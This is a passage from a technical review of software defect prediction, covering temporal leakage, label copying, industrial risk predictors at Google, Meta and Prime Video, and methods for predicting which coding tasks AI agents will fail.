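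The results depended heavily on the date used to divide the data. The steadiest of the five methods overall, by Nam and Kim, counts how many of a module's measurements are above the median and needs no labelled examples from the past. Its F1 score, which combines precision and recall (1 is perfect), was above 0.8 at one dividing date and about 0.35 at a date six months later.

AUROC, by contrast, hardly changed with the date. Its standard deviation stayed below 0.05 for all five methods, while that of F1 ranged from 0.05 to 0.09. The reason may be that F1, unlike AUROC, depends on the share of records that are defective, which was 15% in Xalan 2.4 and 99% in Xalan 2.7. The instability may therefore come more from changes in how common defects were than from changes in how well the predictors ranked modules. The predictors did not rank modules very well in any period, with average AUROCs between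 0.55 and 0.64.

The mix of projects also changes over time, with Xerces only in the early data and Camel only in the late data. Bangash and colleagues split the timeline in half to check whether this caused the variation, and found even more variation within each half. That doesn't separate the effect of project mix from the effect of time, because the mix still changes within each half and each half has less data.

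In this experiment, training on future data made little difference to the scores on average. Nam and Kim's method had an F1 of 0.492 with ordinary cross-validation and 0.487 in time order. For median standardization, the winner of the test of 24, F1 fell from 0.389 to 0.345, but AUROC rose from 0.468 to 0.553. Bangash and colleagues describe the differences as small to negligible, but they rightly argue that training on future data is wrong whatever its effect.

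One likely reason is that all the training data came from other projects, so a predictor couldn't learn from a later version of the test file. Time travel is probably more harmful when the training and test data come from the same project. Bangash and colleagues cite Tan and co-authors (2015), who found that cross-validation gave misleading precision for predictions about single changes. They also cite Jimenez and co-authors (2019), whose vulnerability predictors looked ready for use until the researchers restricted them to information available at the time. Performance then quickly fell to an unacceptable level.

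The choice of data affected the ranking of methods more than time order did. Nam and Kim's method had been the worst of these five in the original test of 24 methods. In Bangash and colleagues' test, it came first both in time order and with ordinary cross-validation, while median standardization came fourth or fifth. Bangash and colleagues used only one type of classifier and fewer projects, and either difference could have caused the reversal.

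### Drift in just-in-time prediction

Projects also change after a team has trained its predictor. New developers join, the architecture changes, and the kinds of code changes that used to cause bugs may stop doing so. Bangash and colleagues cite McIntosh and Kamei (2017), who found that a just-in-time predictor's ability to tell buggy changes from clean ones can vary over time.

Retraining often on recent changes keeps the training examples up to date, but those changes have the worst labels. If a team waits only a month for bugs to surface, many buggy changes are still labeled clean. Waiting a year makes the labels more reliable, but the project may have changed by then. No waiting period solves both problems, and the best compromise depends on how quickly a project changes and how quickly its users find bugs.

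### Files that keep their labels

Even when a test respects time order, a predictor can score well by repeating labels from its training data. Most files survive from one release to the next, and most of those keep the same label. *From Illusion to Insight* examines this in six Java projects, training on one release and testing on the next. The share of files in the new release with both new code and a new label ranged from 1.5% in Groovy to 10.6% in HBase.

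The researchers therefore tried a rule that needs no training. It gives each old file its label from the previous release and labels every new file clean. They compared this rule with a random forest that used an OpenAI model's numerical summaries of the code.

| Project | F1, copied labels | F1, random forest | AUROC, copied labels | AUROC, random forest |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Lucene | 0.74 | 0.72 | 0.79 | 0.89 |
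| Groovy | 0.72 | 0.64 | 0.67 | 0.81 |
| Derby | 0.69 | 0.69 | 0.80 | 0.87 |
| Camel | 0.57 | 0.54 | 0.57 | 0.80 |
| HBase | 0.60 | 0.56 | 0.61 | 0.71 |
| JRuby | 0.56 | 0.54 | 0.73 | 0.85 |

F1 here is the average of the scores for finding defective files and for finding clean ones, which makes it higher than the score for defects alone. Predicting that every file in Lucene is clean finds no defects but still scores 0.48.

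Copying matched or beat the forest on F1 in every project, but the forest always had the higher AUROC. This is partly because copying produces only two risk scores, whereas a forest can rank suspicious files against each other, which would help a team decide what to inspect first. The word "illusion" in the paper's title is therefore fair for the F1 scores but too strong for the AUROCs.

The forest did badly on files whose label had changed, which matter most for a new release. Among Lucene files with edited code, its F1 was 0.90 if the label stayed the same and 0.24 if it changed. The comparison is a little unfair, since any model that relies on a file's past will fail on files chosen because their label changed. But the few successes weren't very encouraging either. Another model in the study, a simple linear classifier, was right about 53 of 91 Lucene files whose label had changed. It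 had given the same answers in the previous release, when all 53 were wrong, and they became right only because the labels changed.

The researchers then gave language models the edits and each file's old label, and asked whether the label should change. The model with the best F1 (0.70 on Lucene) found none of the newly introduced bugs. To find more of these bugs, the researchers set up a debate in which one model analysed the edit, a second proposed a label, a third criticised the proposal and a fourth decided.

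In Lucene, the debate flagged 52% of the roughly 25 files with new bugs, but also 29% of the roughly 860 edited files that had been clean and stayed clean. That is about 13 buggy files found and 250 false alarms. The debate's overall F1 was 0.51, well below the 0.73 to 0.74 for copying labels. The models all date from 2025 or earlier, and current models might do a lot better, but comparing them with copied labels would still be a good first test.

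### Complex models on cleaner data

Large neural networks can memorise more than simple models, so cleaner tests might lower their scores the most. *From Illusion to Insight* reports a result consistent with this. A deep belief network, an early kind of neural network, had reportedly outperformed conventional classifiers at predicting defects from code. In the new comparison, its AUROC was between 0.53 and 0.70 on five projects, and the random forest beat it on all five. However, the forest had an advantage because it used much newer summaries of the code.

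Scores fell further on PrimeVul, for which Ding and colleagues improved the labels, removed duplicate functions and split the functions by date. StarCoder2, a language model for code with 7 billion parameters, had an F1 of 68.26% on BigVul and 3.09% on PrimeVul.

This comparison changes several things at once, so it doesn't show how much of the fall came from duplicates, labels or time order. Vulnerable functions are also rare in PrimeVul, at 2.9% of the total, which by itself lowers F1. Even so, an F1 of 3.09% is poor, because flagging every function would score nearly 6% if the test data have the same share of vulnerable functions.

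Ding and colleagues also gave models pairs of functions, one vulnerable and one with the vulnerability fixed. GPT-4 did no better than guessing, even when asked to reason step by step. These results are good evidence against the old BigVul score, which came from data where one in eight vulnerable test functions had a copy in the training set and three-quarters of the "vulnerable" labels were wrong. The results don't show what current models can find, because GPT-4 and StarCoder2 are now several generations old.

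Ding and colleagues proposed a more practical score, the share of vulnerabilities that a detector misses when its false alarm rate must stay below a limit such as 0.5%. Later researchers have adopted some of the same precautions. Xu and colleagues split their bioinformatics data by date and tested nine language models on it. One of them, CodeT5, had an F1 of 58% when trained and tested on Devign, but its score fell by about half or more on bioinformatics programs. Some of that fall must come from the change in how common defects are, since 48% of Devign's functions are labelled "vulnerable" and only 7% of the functions in the Scanpy test are defective.

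A complex model can keep its lead over a simpler one after researchers remove leakage. Soltaniani and Ghafari (2026), in *From Data Leak to Secret Misses*, studied detectors for passwords and keys that developers left in their code. In the standard data set, 69% of the samples had an exact duplicate. They compared a random forest with GraphCodeBERT, a neural network trained on code, and scored both with the Matthews correlation coefficient, where 0 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect.

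| Test | Random forest | GraphCodeBERT |
|---|---:|---:|
| All samples | 0.89 | 0.97 |
| Without exact duplicates | 0.77 | 0.92 |
| Only on samples unlike any other | 0.65 | 0.90 |

The last test may be harder for reasons besides leakage, since unusual samples are probably harder to classify. But both models were tested on the same samples, and GraphCodeBERT's lead grew from 0.08 to 0.25. The duplicates had hidden most of that lead because the simpler model could memorise them too.

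## Defect predictors used in software companies

Even when a defect predictor is tested on clean data in time order, its score only measures how well it would have sorted old code. Whether the predictor prevents bugs depends on what developers do with its predictions, and few researchers have studied that. In *Perceptions, Expectations, and Challenges in Defect Prediction*, Wan, Xia and colleagues call the field's practical value unclear after more than four decades of research. *Bug Prediction*, a survey chapter from about 2018, found almost no use of defect predictors in industry, apart from a few abandoned projects on GitHub.

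### Google's warnings about risky files

At Google, a second developer reviews each change before it enters the shared code. According to Google (2011), half of the code base changed every month, so the author and reviewer of a change often didn't know when a file had a long history of bugs. Google decided to mark such files, which it called hot spots, in its review system.

Lewis, Lin and colleagues (2013), in *Does Bug Prediction Support Human Developers?*, first showed volunteer developers the results of two algorithms. The first, FixCache, keeps a list of about 10% of a project's files, and adds a file when someone changes it, finds a bug in it or changes it together with a faulty file. In earlier tests, 73% to 95% of bugs were in files that were on the list at the time. The other algorithm, by Rahman and colleagues, ranks files by how many bug-fixing changes they have had.

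Google built its tool on the simple count. Rahman and co-authors had found that it did almost as well as much more expensive methods. It was also easy to explain, and a developer who disagreed with a warning could not dispute the number behind it. The first version worked like this:

1. Find every change linked to a bug report, and check in the bug database that the report was about a bug and not a feature request.
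2. Ignore files that developers have since deleted.
3. Count the bug-fixing changes to each remaining file.
4. List the top 10% of files.

Developers thought the list looked right but complained that it still included files they had already repaired. A repaired file keeps its history of fixes, so they could not get it off the list. Google therefore gave recent fixes much more weight than old ones, and a file with no new fixes gradually dropped out. The final version, known as time-weighted risk, showed the top 20 files instead of the top 10%.

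When a reviewer opened a change to one of these files, a warning appeared. Google hoped the reviewer would then spend longer on the change or pass it to someone more experienced. Lewis and colleagues compared developers' behaviour before and after the warnings and found no significant difference.

This comparison had no group of developers who worked without warnings over the same period, so another change at Google could have hidden a small effect. But developers also didn't find the tool useful, according to one of its creators, quoted in Boyter (2015), *Issues with Google's Bug Prediction Algorithm*. Whether or not they already knew that a file was a hot spot, they didn't learn how to improve it. The creator compared the tool to a compiler that reports that your code is buggy without showing where, and repeats the warning after you fix it. Google turned the warnings off, partly because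 it worried that they would distract developers from more specific warnings from other tools.

*Does Bug Prediction Support Human Developers?* (Peters, 2013), a review of the study by Lewis and colleagues, lists three properties that developers told the researchers they wanted from a predictor: a message they can act on, an obvious reason for the warning, and a preference for files that are causing trouble now. Time-weighted risk had the last two but not the first. Its preference for current trouble also had a drawback. Every bug fix adds to a file's score, so a reviewer who took a warning seriously and got a bug fixed would push the file up the list.

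Some teams did like having the tool's report on their own files, which helped them choose what to restructure. Teams make that decision occasionally and for whole files, so a list of files suits it better than it suits the review of a single change.

### Risk ratings for single changes

Just-in-time predictors suit code review better because they rate individual code changes. Kamei, Shihab and colleagues, in *A Large-Scale Empirical Study of Just-in-Time Quality Assurance*, tested them on six open-source and five commercial projects and found an average accuracy of 68% and a recall of 64%. These figures are modest, but developers can still correct a flagged change before merging it.

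*An Industrial Study on the Risk of Software Changes* (Shihab, Hassan and colleagues, 2012) reports on a study at a large, unnamed company. One of the researchers worked for Research In Motion, which made BlackBerry phones. For a year, more than 450 developers could mark each change they submitted as risky or not. A change was risky if it needed extra care in review or testing, whether or not it contained a bug. For example, a change to how often a program saves a user's work could be risky because it affects so many people.

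The researchers used more than 7,000 marked changes to train logistic regressions, simple statistical models that turn a weighted sum of measurements into a probability. The models identified 67% of the changes that developers had called risky. When each developer had a separate model, precision was 87% better than random guessing, compared with 37% better when each team had one. These gains are relative, so if 10% of changes were risky, an 87% improvement would mean a precision of just under 19%.

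The predictions helped the company decide which changes should get more review or testing. Shihab and colleagues report that the company was using them in practice and found them very valuable, especially for changes by inexperienced developers. This is plausible, since a new developer may not recognise a change that colleagues would worry about. But the evidence that the predictions were useful is the company's own opinion. When measured, the models agreed fairly well with developers' judgements of risk, but this doesn't show that they prevented failures.

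### Meta's code freezes

Meta uses predictions to decide which code changes to hold back when an outage would be unusually costly or few engineers are on duty, such as during the Black Friday weekend. At such times, companies often impose a code freeze, in which nobody may release new code. Meta later narrowed its freezes to the parts of its code that experts had listed as risky. The lists needed constant updating and also blocked harmless changes, such as an edit to a comment in a listed file.

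*Moving Faster and Reducing Risk* (Abreu, Murali and colleagues, 2024) describes the system that replaced the lists. A logistic regression gives every change a risk score from about a dozen measurements, and the system blocks changes that score above a threshold. Most of the measurements resemble those in academic predictors. Others record whether an earlier change to the same file caused a severe incident and whether the file belongs to a critical service. Meta preferred measurements that developers could understand and act on. When the system blocks a change, the review page shows the developer the reasons for the score and possible ways to lower it.

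The researchers compared this regression with several language models. The best was iDiffLlama, which Meta had trained on its own code and past changes, and then on examples of changes that did or did not cause incidents. The test used 181,052 changes from July to October 2023, all later than the training data. Of these, 305 had caused severe incidents. Experts at Meta had investigated each incident to find the change responsible, so the labels should be much more accurate than those from SZZ.

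| Changes blocked | Incidents caught, regression | Incidents caught, iDiffLlama | Changes blocked per incident caught, iDiffLlama |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 5% | 18.7% | 26.2% | 113 |
| 10% | 27.9% | 42.3% | 140 |
| 50% | 84.6% | 88.5% | 335 |

Precision is below 1% in every row, far lower than in most of the academic results that researchers have called unusable. The predictor is still useful if the alternative is to block every change. At the 50% setting, which Meta uses for periods like Black Friday, half of all changes can go ahead. About one in 2,600 of those would cause a severe incident, compared with one in 594 among all changes.

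This was a controlled comparison between predictors, because each ranked the same past changes. It did not compare periods with and without a predictor. An incident counts as caught if the system would have held back the change that caused it, but the developer may simply wait until Monday and release the same code. Some incidents would then happen later, when more engineers are at work and fewer customers are affected. This delay still helps Meta, but less than preventing the incidents would. Abreu and colleagues acknowledge that it would also be useful to measure the number and impact of incidents and the disruption to developers.

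The language model iDiffLlama also transferred well to changes from a second organisation within Meta. At the 5% setting, it caught 21.9% of 160 incidents there, while that organisation's existing regression caught 11.9%. In the benchmark of 24 cross-project methods, however, the product's own data usually gave better predictions than data from elsewhere. Transfer is easier within one company because both organisations define incidents the same way and use similar tools. iDiffLlama's general training on Meta's past changes may also have included some from the second organisation.

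In *Moving Faster and Reducing Risk*, a talk on the same work, Abreu (2024) said that Meta planned to replace the regression with iDiffLlama. *Leveraging Risk Models to Improve Productivity for Effective Code Un-Freeze at Scale* (Mockus and Abreu, 2025) continues the research under the name "un-freeze". Meta (2025) reports that during a major event in 2024, developers released more than 10,000 changes that a freeze would previously have blocked, and that this had "minimal production impact". It also reports 19 uses for its risk scores.

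This is Meta's own account, and it doesn't include the number of incidents. At the rates in the 2023 test, 10,000 randomly chosen changes would cause about 17 severe incidents, and 10,000 from the safer half would cause about four. An incident count from the 2024 event would therefore help show how much the predictor contributed.

Prime Video, Amazon's streaming service, wants to relax its freezes in a similar way. *Deployment Risk Assessment Using Diff-Aware Features* (2026) explains that the company blocks every change during live events, although only about 5% of changes have caused incidents. The predictor uses only the content of a change, because Prime Video's services change so often that their history soon goes out of date, and developers who are new to a service have no history there.

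On 2024 data held out of training, the predictor had a precision of 92.6% and a recall of 78.8%. If 50 of 1,000 changes would cause incidents, the predictor would flag about 43 changes at those rates, 39 of them correctly, and clear 957, including 11 harmful ones. A complete freeze would have stopped those 11 as well, so the researchers go too far when they suggest that the predictor could shrink freezes "without compromising safety". Smaller freezes may still be worthwhile if Prime Video can undo a bad release quickly.

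These results also come from past data. The researchers planned to run the predictor next in shadow mode, where it scores live changes without affecting their release. That would test its accuracy under real conditions, but not how developers respond to it.

### Accurate and actionable warnings

A warning is accurate if the code it marks is more likely to fail, and actionable if whoever receives it can do something useful that they would not have done anyway. Google's developers agreed with most of the list, so accuracy was probably not the main problem. But reviewers were already reading every change, and the warning didn't show what to look for.

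Some simple arithmetic shows why accuracy alone is not enough. Let *p* be the probability that a flagged change would cause a failure, *e* the chance that acting on the warning prevents it, *L* the cost of the failure and *c* the cost of acting. Acting is worthwhile on average if

*p* × *e* × *L* > *c*.

At Meta's 5% setting, *p* is about 1 in 113 for iDiffLlama. If a delay always prevented the incident, blocking would be worthwhile whenever an incident did more harm than 113 delays. That seems likely for an outage on a service with very many users. If a delay prevented only half of the incidents, the threshold would be 226 delays.

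At Google, *e* seems to have been close to zero, since the warnings did not noticeably change what reviewers did. A better algorithm would have raised *p* but left the product near zero. The cost-based scores that Herbold used for cross-project methods do not account for this, because they count every defect in a flagged module as avoided.

Meta changes its threshold because of the same arithmetic. Blocking 50% of changes instead of 10% would catch another 141 incidents in the test data, but it would also block about 72,000 more changes, or more than 500 for each extra incident. This may be reasonable for a few days around Black Friday, but not on ordinary days.

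The two companies differed in more than actionability. Meta scored changes instead of files, had better labels and blocked risky code instead of just warning about it. A randomised trial could separate these effects, for example by giving some teams warnings, others blocks and a third group neither, then counting incidents. Neither company's results come from such a trial. The actionability explanation fits the results well, but it rests partly on what Google's developers said afterwards.

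The creator of Google's tool thought automated uses were the most promising, such as running the tests most likely to fail first. Shihab and colleagues mention that Microsoft's tool CRANE already helped prioritise tests this way. A wrong prediction does little harm if all the tests eventually run, and nobody has to be persuaded to read a warning.

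## Predicting which coding tasks an agent will fail

The predictors at Meta and Prime Video rate existing code changes. Before an agent starts a task, there is no change to rate, so a predictor has to work from the task, the agent and the results of earlier runs.

Predicting which tasks an agent will fail can only work if some tasks are reliably harder than others, and they are. *Continue or Restart?* (Srinivasan, Li et al., 2026) examined 147,002 runs from four agents, each a different combination of model and scaffold. (Tim Menzies, who co-wrote several of the defect studies above, is also a co-author of this paper.) It measured how alike the runs of one task are, on a scale from 0 (no more alike than runs of different tasks) to 1 (all runs of a task end the same way). The four agents scored between 0.71 and 0.82, so an agent that fails a task once will probably fail it again.

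### Ability minus difficulty

Ge and colleagues predict success with item response theory (IRT), which examiners have used for tests such as the SAT. Each agent has an ability and each task has a difficulty, both on the same scale. The chance of success depends only on the gap between them:

P(success) = sigmoid(ability − difficulty), where sigmoid(x) = 1 / (1 + e^(−x))

An agent has a 50% chance of solving a task whose difficulty equals its ability. An agent with an ability of 1.5 has a 73% chance of solving a task of difficulty 0.5, but a 12% chance of solving one of difficulty 3.5.

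Researchers can't observe an agent's ability or a task's difficulty directly, so they estimate both from a table of which agents solved which tasks. A program searches for the values that best fit the table. A task that only the strongest agents solve gets a high difficulty, and an agent that solves such tasks gets a high ability.

The formula assumes that the same tasks are hard for every agent. This seems roughly right for coding. *DARE* (Lee, Jung and Nam, 2026) divided 125 agents that had attempted all 500 tasks in SWE-bench Verified into groups and ranked the tasks by each group's failure rate. The rankings from older and newer agents had a correlation of 0.92, where 1 would mean identical rankings. The lowest correlation was 0.81, between small groups of agents with OpenAI models (12 agents) and Anthropic models (9 agents).

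Ordinary IRT can't make predictions for an agent or task missing from the table, because it has no estimate of that agent's ability or that task's difficulty. Ge and colleagues therefore estimate both from information available in advance.

### Model plus scaffold

For agents, they split ability into two parts:

P(success) = sigmoid(model ability + scaffold ability − task difficulty)

Suppose a model has an ability of 2.0, its scaffold has an ability of −0.5 and the task has a difficulty of 0.5. The combined ability exceeds the difficulty by 1.0, so the chance of success is 73%. With a better scaffold, rated 0.5, the difference is 2.0 and the chance rises to 88%. A developer can make this prediction without running the new combination if the data include other agents that used the model and others that used the scaffold.

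The split also lets Ge and colleagues combine the results of four benchmarks, because many models and scaffolds appear on more than one public leaderboard, though few agents do. Ge and colleagues used SWE-bench Verified, the harder SWE-bench Pro, Terminal-Bench 2.0 (work at the command line) and GSO, where the agent must make a program nearly as fast as an expert's version. On the combined scale, the average difficulty was −0.87 for SWE-bench Verified, 0.41 for SWE-bench Pro and 2.91 for GSO.

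Simple addition fits the data as well as any alternative tested. A further test used Terminal-Bench 2.0, whose creators ran every model with the same scaffold, Terminus 2. Model abilities estimated from those runs alone had a correlation of 0.97 with those estimated from the full data, which included about three scaffolds per model on average.

The scaffold ratings are less reliable. Of 72 scaffolds, 46 appear only once in the data, so the program can't separate their effect from the model's. Scaffolds that appear once with a strong model tend to get high ratings. Claude Code's rating is surprisingly low (−0.71), but it matches the data, since Claude Opus 4.5 did better with four other scaffolds on Terminal-Bench 2.0. Ge and colleagues warn that adding the model and scaffold ratings may also fit less well in future, because companies increasingly train a model to work with a particular scaffold.

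### Difficulty from a description of the task

For a task that no agent has attempted, Ge and colleagues estimate the difficulty in four steps:

1. Fit IRT to past results, which gives each old task a difficulty.
2. Describe each old task with a list of numbers, called features.
3. Find weights for the features so that their weighted sum comes close to the known difficulties.
4. Compute the same features for the new task, apply the weights, and put the resulting difficulty into the formula with the agent's known ability.

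They find the weights by ridge regression, which minimises

Σ (difficulty − weighted sum of features − constant)² + λ × Σ (weight)²

The second term penalises large weights. Without it, the regression could fit the old tasks too closely when there are many features and few tasks. SWE-bench Verified, for example, has only 400 tasks for training after a fifth are set aside for testing. A larger λ strengthens the penalty, and Ge and colleagues choose it by cross-validation within the training tasks.

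The features come from language models. One set is an embedding, a long list of numbers that a model uses internally to represent a text, here the problem statement followed by the reference solution. The other set is 15 ratings. Claude Opus 4.6 gives 12 of them, such as how much specialised knowledge the task needs, whether the description hints at the solution and how complex the correct change is. GPT-5.4 explores the project's code with a few commands and then gives the other three, which include the size of the project and whether the fix is likely to stay within one function.

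### Results on new tasks, agents and benchmarks

Ge and colleagues tested their predictor by leaving out tasks, then agents, then a whole benchmark. All scores are AUROCs.

| Left out of training | Benchmark | Baseline | Best predictor | Oracle |
|---|---|---:|---:|---:|
| A fifth of the tasks | SWE-bench Verified | 0.718 | 0.841 | 0.945 |
| | SWE-bench Pro | 0.656 | 0.763 | 0.918 |
| | GSO | 0.718 | 0.787 | 0.916 |
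| | Terminal-Bench 2.0 | 0.732 | 0.794 | 0.932 |
| Combinations of known models and scaffolds | SWE-bench Verified | 0.852 | 0.930 | 0.949 |
| | Terminal-Bench 2.0 | 0.839 | 0.923 | 0.935 |
| The whole benchmark | SWE-bench Pro | 0.571 | 0.696 | 0.913 |
| | GSO | 0.637 | 0.743 | 0.912 |

The oracle is an IRT model fitted to all the results, including those it is then tested on, so its score is a ceiling for this kind of model. That score is below 1, partly because agents sometimes fail an easy task or solve a hard one.

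The baseline depends on what was held out. For new tasks, it predicts each agent's average success rate on every task. This gives an AUROC of 0.718 on SWE-bench Verified, because pooled AUROC rises when a predictor ranks stronger agents above weaker ones. The task features raise the AUROC to 0.841, which closes a little over half the gap between the baseline and the oracle. On the other three benchmarks, they close between 31% and 41% of the gap.

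The scores for new combinations are much higher because other agents have already attempted the tasks. The baseline, each task's average success rate among those agents, scores 0.852 on SWE-bench Verified. Adding the abilities of the model and scaffold raises the score to 0.930, close to the oracle.

However, the method can't make predictions for an agent whose model or scaffold is missing from the data. Ge and colleagues left such agents out of the tests, along with agents that combine several models and agents whose model is undisclosed. This is a serious limitation because many people would want predictions for newly released models.

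Predictions for a new benchmark are considerably worse than predictions for new tasks on a familiar one. Ge and colleagues call the new-benchmark predictions a coarse first estimate, to be refined once some agents have attempted the benchmark.

All of these scores may be slightly too high. Ge and colleagues chose their embedding model from 17 candidates by its score on held-out tasks in SWE-bench Verified. They also hand-picked the 15 ratings from a list of 28 because those 15 were useful across all the benchmarks. They used a different random split for this but the same tasks, so SWE-bench Pro and GSO were not entirely unseen when they later served as the new benchmark in tests. The effect is probably small, since the scores of the 17 embedding models differed by only 0.03. The choice of model for the ratings made more difference on GSO, where the combined predictor scored 0.80 with Claude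 Opus 4.6 and 0.70 with GPT-5.4.

Because the main measure throughout is AUROC, it is unclear whether agents solve about 70% of the tasks they are predicted to have a 70% chance of solving.

Ge and colleagues also tried using the predictions to save money on testing. Their program starts with the predicted ability of a new combination and gives the agent the task with a predicted chance of success closest to 50%. That task is the most informative because its result is hardest to foresee. After each result, the program updates its ability estimate.

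In a trial with 30 combinations, the predicted ability was off by 0.79 on average before the agent had attempted any tasks. An error that large can turn a true 50% chance into a predicted 69%. Estimating ability from random tasks, without a prediction, took about ten tasks to match that accuracy, and after about 40 tasks the two approaches were equally accurate. Running all 500 SWE-bench Verified tasks costs $350 to $500, so skipping ten saves only $7 to $10. The saving would matter more on a benchmark where each attempt takes days.

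### Defect measurements applied to agents

Al-Haque and Johnson (2026) argue in *What Makes Software Issue Resolution Tasks Difficult for Agents?* that ratings and embeddings from language models are hard to reproduce. They use counts instead, many of them from just-in-time defect prediction. A change spread over many files and places is more likely to introduce a bug, so they ask whether an agent is also more likely to fail when the correct change is spread out.

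Al-Haque and Johnson took their data from Together AI's *CoderForge-Preview* (2026), a public collection of 258,000 runs by one agent, the model Qwen3-Coder-480B in the scaffold OpenHands. They used 45,769 of its tasks, from 1,553 repositories, each containing a project's code and its history. About four-fifths of the tasks come from SWE-Smith, whose creators inserted bugs into real Python projects. The rest come from SWE-Rebench, which uses changes that developers actually made.

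The agent attempted each task 4.8 times on average. It always succeeded on 49.8% of the tasks, always failed on 32.5%, and had mixed results on the other 17.7%. The main prediction target was whether at least one attempt would succeed, which happened for 67.5% of the tasks.

Al-Haque and Johnson began with 63 measurements and dropped nine that largely repeated others. The remaining 54 fall into three groups:

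- 13 describe the reference solution, such as lines added and deleted, the number of separate places edited and the distance between them.
- 14 describe the repository, such as its size in bytes, its number of files and how deeply its folders are nested.
- 27 describe the wording of the problem statement, such as its length, the number of pronouns per sentence and how many phrases each "and" joins together.

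They trained several kinds of predictor on 80% of the tasks and tested them on the other 20%. XGBoost, which adds up the outputs of many small decision trees, had an AUROC of 0.863. Its Brier score was 0.129, compared with 0.219 for giving every task the average chance of 67.5%, and its probabilities were well calibrated. The table shows how XGBoost performed with only some of the measurements. The last column gives the share of the variation in tasks' success rates that it explained.

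| Measurements | Number | AUROC | Variation in success rate |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Reference solution | 13 | 0.846 | 38% |
| Repository | 14 | 0.839 | 35% |
| Problem statement | 27 | 0.599 | 3% |
| Solution and repository | 27 | 0.861 | 40% |
| All | 54 | 0.863 | 41% |

The three most important measurements were the number of lines deleted, the number of separate edits and the distance between edits. Higher values of each made failure more likely. This resembles the finding about size and spread in just-in-time defect prediction, although here an agent has to make the change.

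The wording of the problem statement had little effect overall, but it mattered more for tasks of medium difficulty. At least one measure of wording was among the five largest influences for 70% of tasks with a predicted chance near the average, compared with only 7% of tasks in the lowest tenth of predicted chances.

The problem statement can still be informative despite the low score for wording. Al-Haque and Johnson measured grammar, which is a poor guide to whether a description is confusing, because a sentence may have three grammatical readings but only one that makes sense to a programmer. When Ge and colleagues gave Claude Opus 4.6 only the problem statement and used its ratings, they got 0.786 on SWE-bench Verified, 0.068 above the baseline.

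It is also unclear how many of the tasks had a proper description. *Agent Lightning v1.0* (2026), which describes a system for training agents, uses SWE-Smith too and reports that 18,033 of the 59,136 released tasks had an empty problem statement. Together AI kept 37,221 SWE-Smith tasks, few enough that it may have removed all the empty ones, but it doesn't mention doing so.

### The reference solution as leakage

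A user deciding whether to have an agent fix a bug doesn't yet have the correct fix. Measurements of the reference solution are therefore leakage in a prediction meant to help with that decision.

Al-Haque and Johnson defend these measurements as the best available stand-in for what a correct solution looks like, and as consistent with just-in-time defect prediction. That comparison is only partly right. Just-in-time predictors also count edited lines and files, but the change already exists when the team needs the prediction, whereas the counts for an agent's task aren't available until somebody has solved it.

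The better defence is that benchmark designers do have the solution, because most coding benchmarks start with a bug that developers have already fixed. Ge and colleagues present their method mainly for designers. Lee and colleagues, who also measure reference solutions, say their work is for benchmark construction and evaluation. Al-Haque and Johnson suggest similar uses, such as checking whether a benchmark consists mostly of easy tasks, or reporting an agent's results separately for easy and hard ones. None of these uses involves leakage, because the designer already has the solution when making the prediction.

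Al-Haque and Johnson go further and suggest that difficulty scores could help developers decide how much to rely on an agent. A developer who has a rough idea of how big a fix will be could look up how well the agent does on fixes of that size. But the study used exact counts from finished solutions. Developers' estimates would be less accurate, and the study didn't measure by how much.

Ge and colleagues added sources of information one at a time and had the language model redo its ratings using only the sources allowed at each step. Their results can be used to estimate how much worse a predictor does without the solution.

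| Information used for the ratings | Who usually has it beforehand | SWE-bench Verified | SWE-bench Pro | GSO |
|---|---|---:|---:|---:|
| None (baseline) | | 0.718 | 0.656 | 0.718 |
| Problem statement | User and designer | 0.786 | 0.718 | 0.710 |
| Also the repository | User and designer | 0.797 | 0.735 | 0.713 |
| Also the tests | Designer | 0.833 | 0.748 | 0.728 |
| Also the reference solution | Designer | 0.845 | 0.750 | 0.774 |

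Without the tests and the solution, a user could realistically get 0.797 on SWE-bench Verified, which keeps about three-fifths of the improvement over the baseline. Most of the improvement remains on SWE-bench Pro. None remains on GSO, where the predictor does no better than one that ignores the task. This makes sense, because a request to speed up a function contains few clues about how hard that will be.

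Another option is to ask the agent's underlying model. In *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence*, Kaddour, Patel and colleagues (2026) gave three models each task's problem statement and let them read the code, but not run or change it. Each model then estimated the chance that an agent based on the same model would succeed. On 100 tasks from SWE-bench Pro, the AUROC was 0.64 for Claude Opus 4.5, 0.62 for GPT-5.2-Codex and 0.53 for Gemini 3 Pro. With so few tasks, these figures are uncertain (the range for Claude Opus 4.5 is 0.49 to 0.78).

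The models could sometimes tell what made a task difficult. One task was to add support for a new dark-mode setting to a web browser. The model gave the agent a 45% chance of success because it would have to know the setting's exact name without looking it up, and the attempt failed. But the estimates were far too high overall. Gemini 3 Pro's estimates averaged 99%, while its agent solved 22% of the tasks.

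These scores look worse than the 0.735 that Ge and colleagues got from the same kind of information on the same benchmark. But Kaddour and colleagues tested each model separately, so differences between strong and weak agents could not raise their scores. Ge and colleagues' regression also learned from a record of past results, which the models did not have.

### Splitting by task or by repository

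Without the reference solution, Al-Haque and Johnson's predictor still has its measurements of the repository, which are available before the work starts and score 0.839 alone. That score looks promising for users, though it may depend on how the researchers divided the data.

Al-Haque and Johnson split their data by task. Together AI lists 37,221 SWE-Smith tasks from only 124 repositories, an average of about 300 each. If 80% of the tasks go into training, a typical repository has about 240 tasks in the training set and 60 in the test set. None of Al-Haque and Johnson's tests leaves out whole repositories, so what follows is an inference and not something they measured.

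Two projects rarely have the same size in bytes, number of files and number of folders. If these numbers change little between tasks in the same project, they identify the project almost as well as its name would. XGBoost could then learn from the 240 training tasks how often the agent succeeds in each project, and use those rates to predict the results of the other 60. This would give a good score without revealing anything about why large or deeply nested projects are hard. What the model learned could be useless for a project outside the training data.

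Repositories could differ in success rate for reasons unrelated to their structure. Al-Haque and Johnson point out that Qwen3-Coder was trained on public code, so it may do better on projects in its training data. A predictor that can identify repositories would pick up this advantage too.

Some of the evidence fits this explanation. Logistic regression, which can't easily memorise individual repositories, scored 0.750 with all the measurements, while XGBoost scored 0.863. Al-Haque and Johnson conclude that difficulty depends non-linearly on the measurements, which is also possible. Lee and colleagues used somewhat different repository measurements, such as how often developers had changed the files, and tested them on benchmark sections left out of training. The contribution of these measurements to the predictions had almost no correlation with how often agents failed (0.03).

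Measurements of the solution held up much better in the same test, with a correlation of 0.41. *Harvesting SWE Benchmarks from Wild Vibe Coding Sessions* (2026) also provides direct evidence that these measurements do more than identify the repository. It compares tasks within the same repository, using 239 tasks with 36 runs each. Success rates were lower when the reference solution changed more lines (correlation −0.42) or more files (−0.35). The 61 tasks that no run solved had a median of 766 changed lines, about twice the median for the other tasks.

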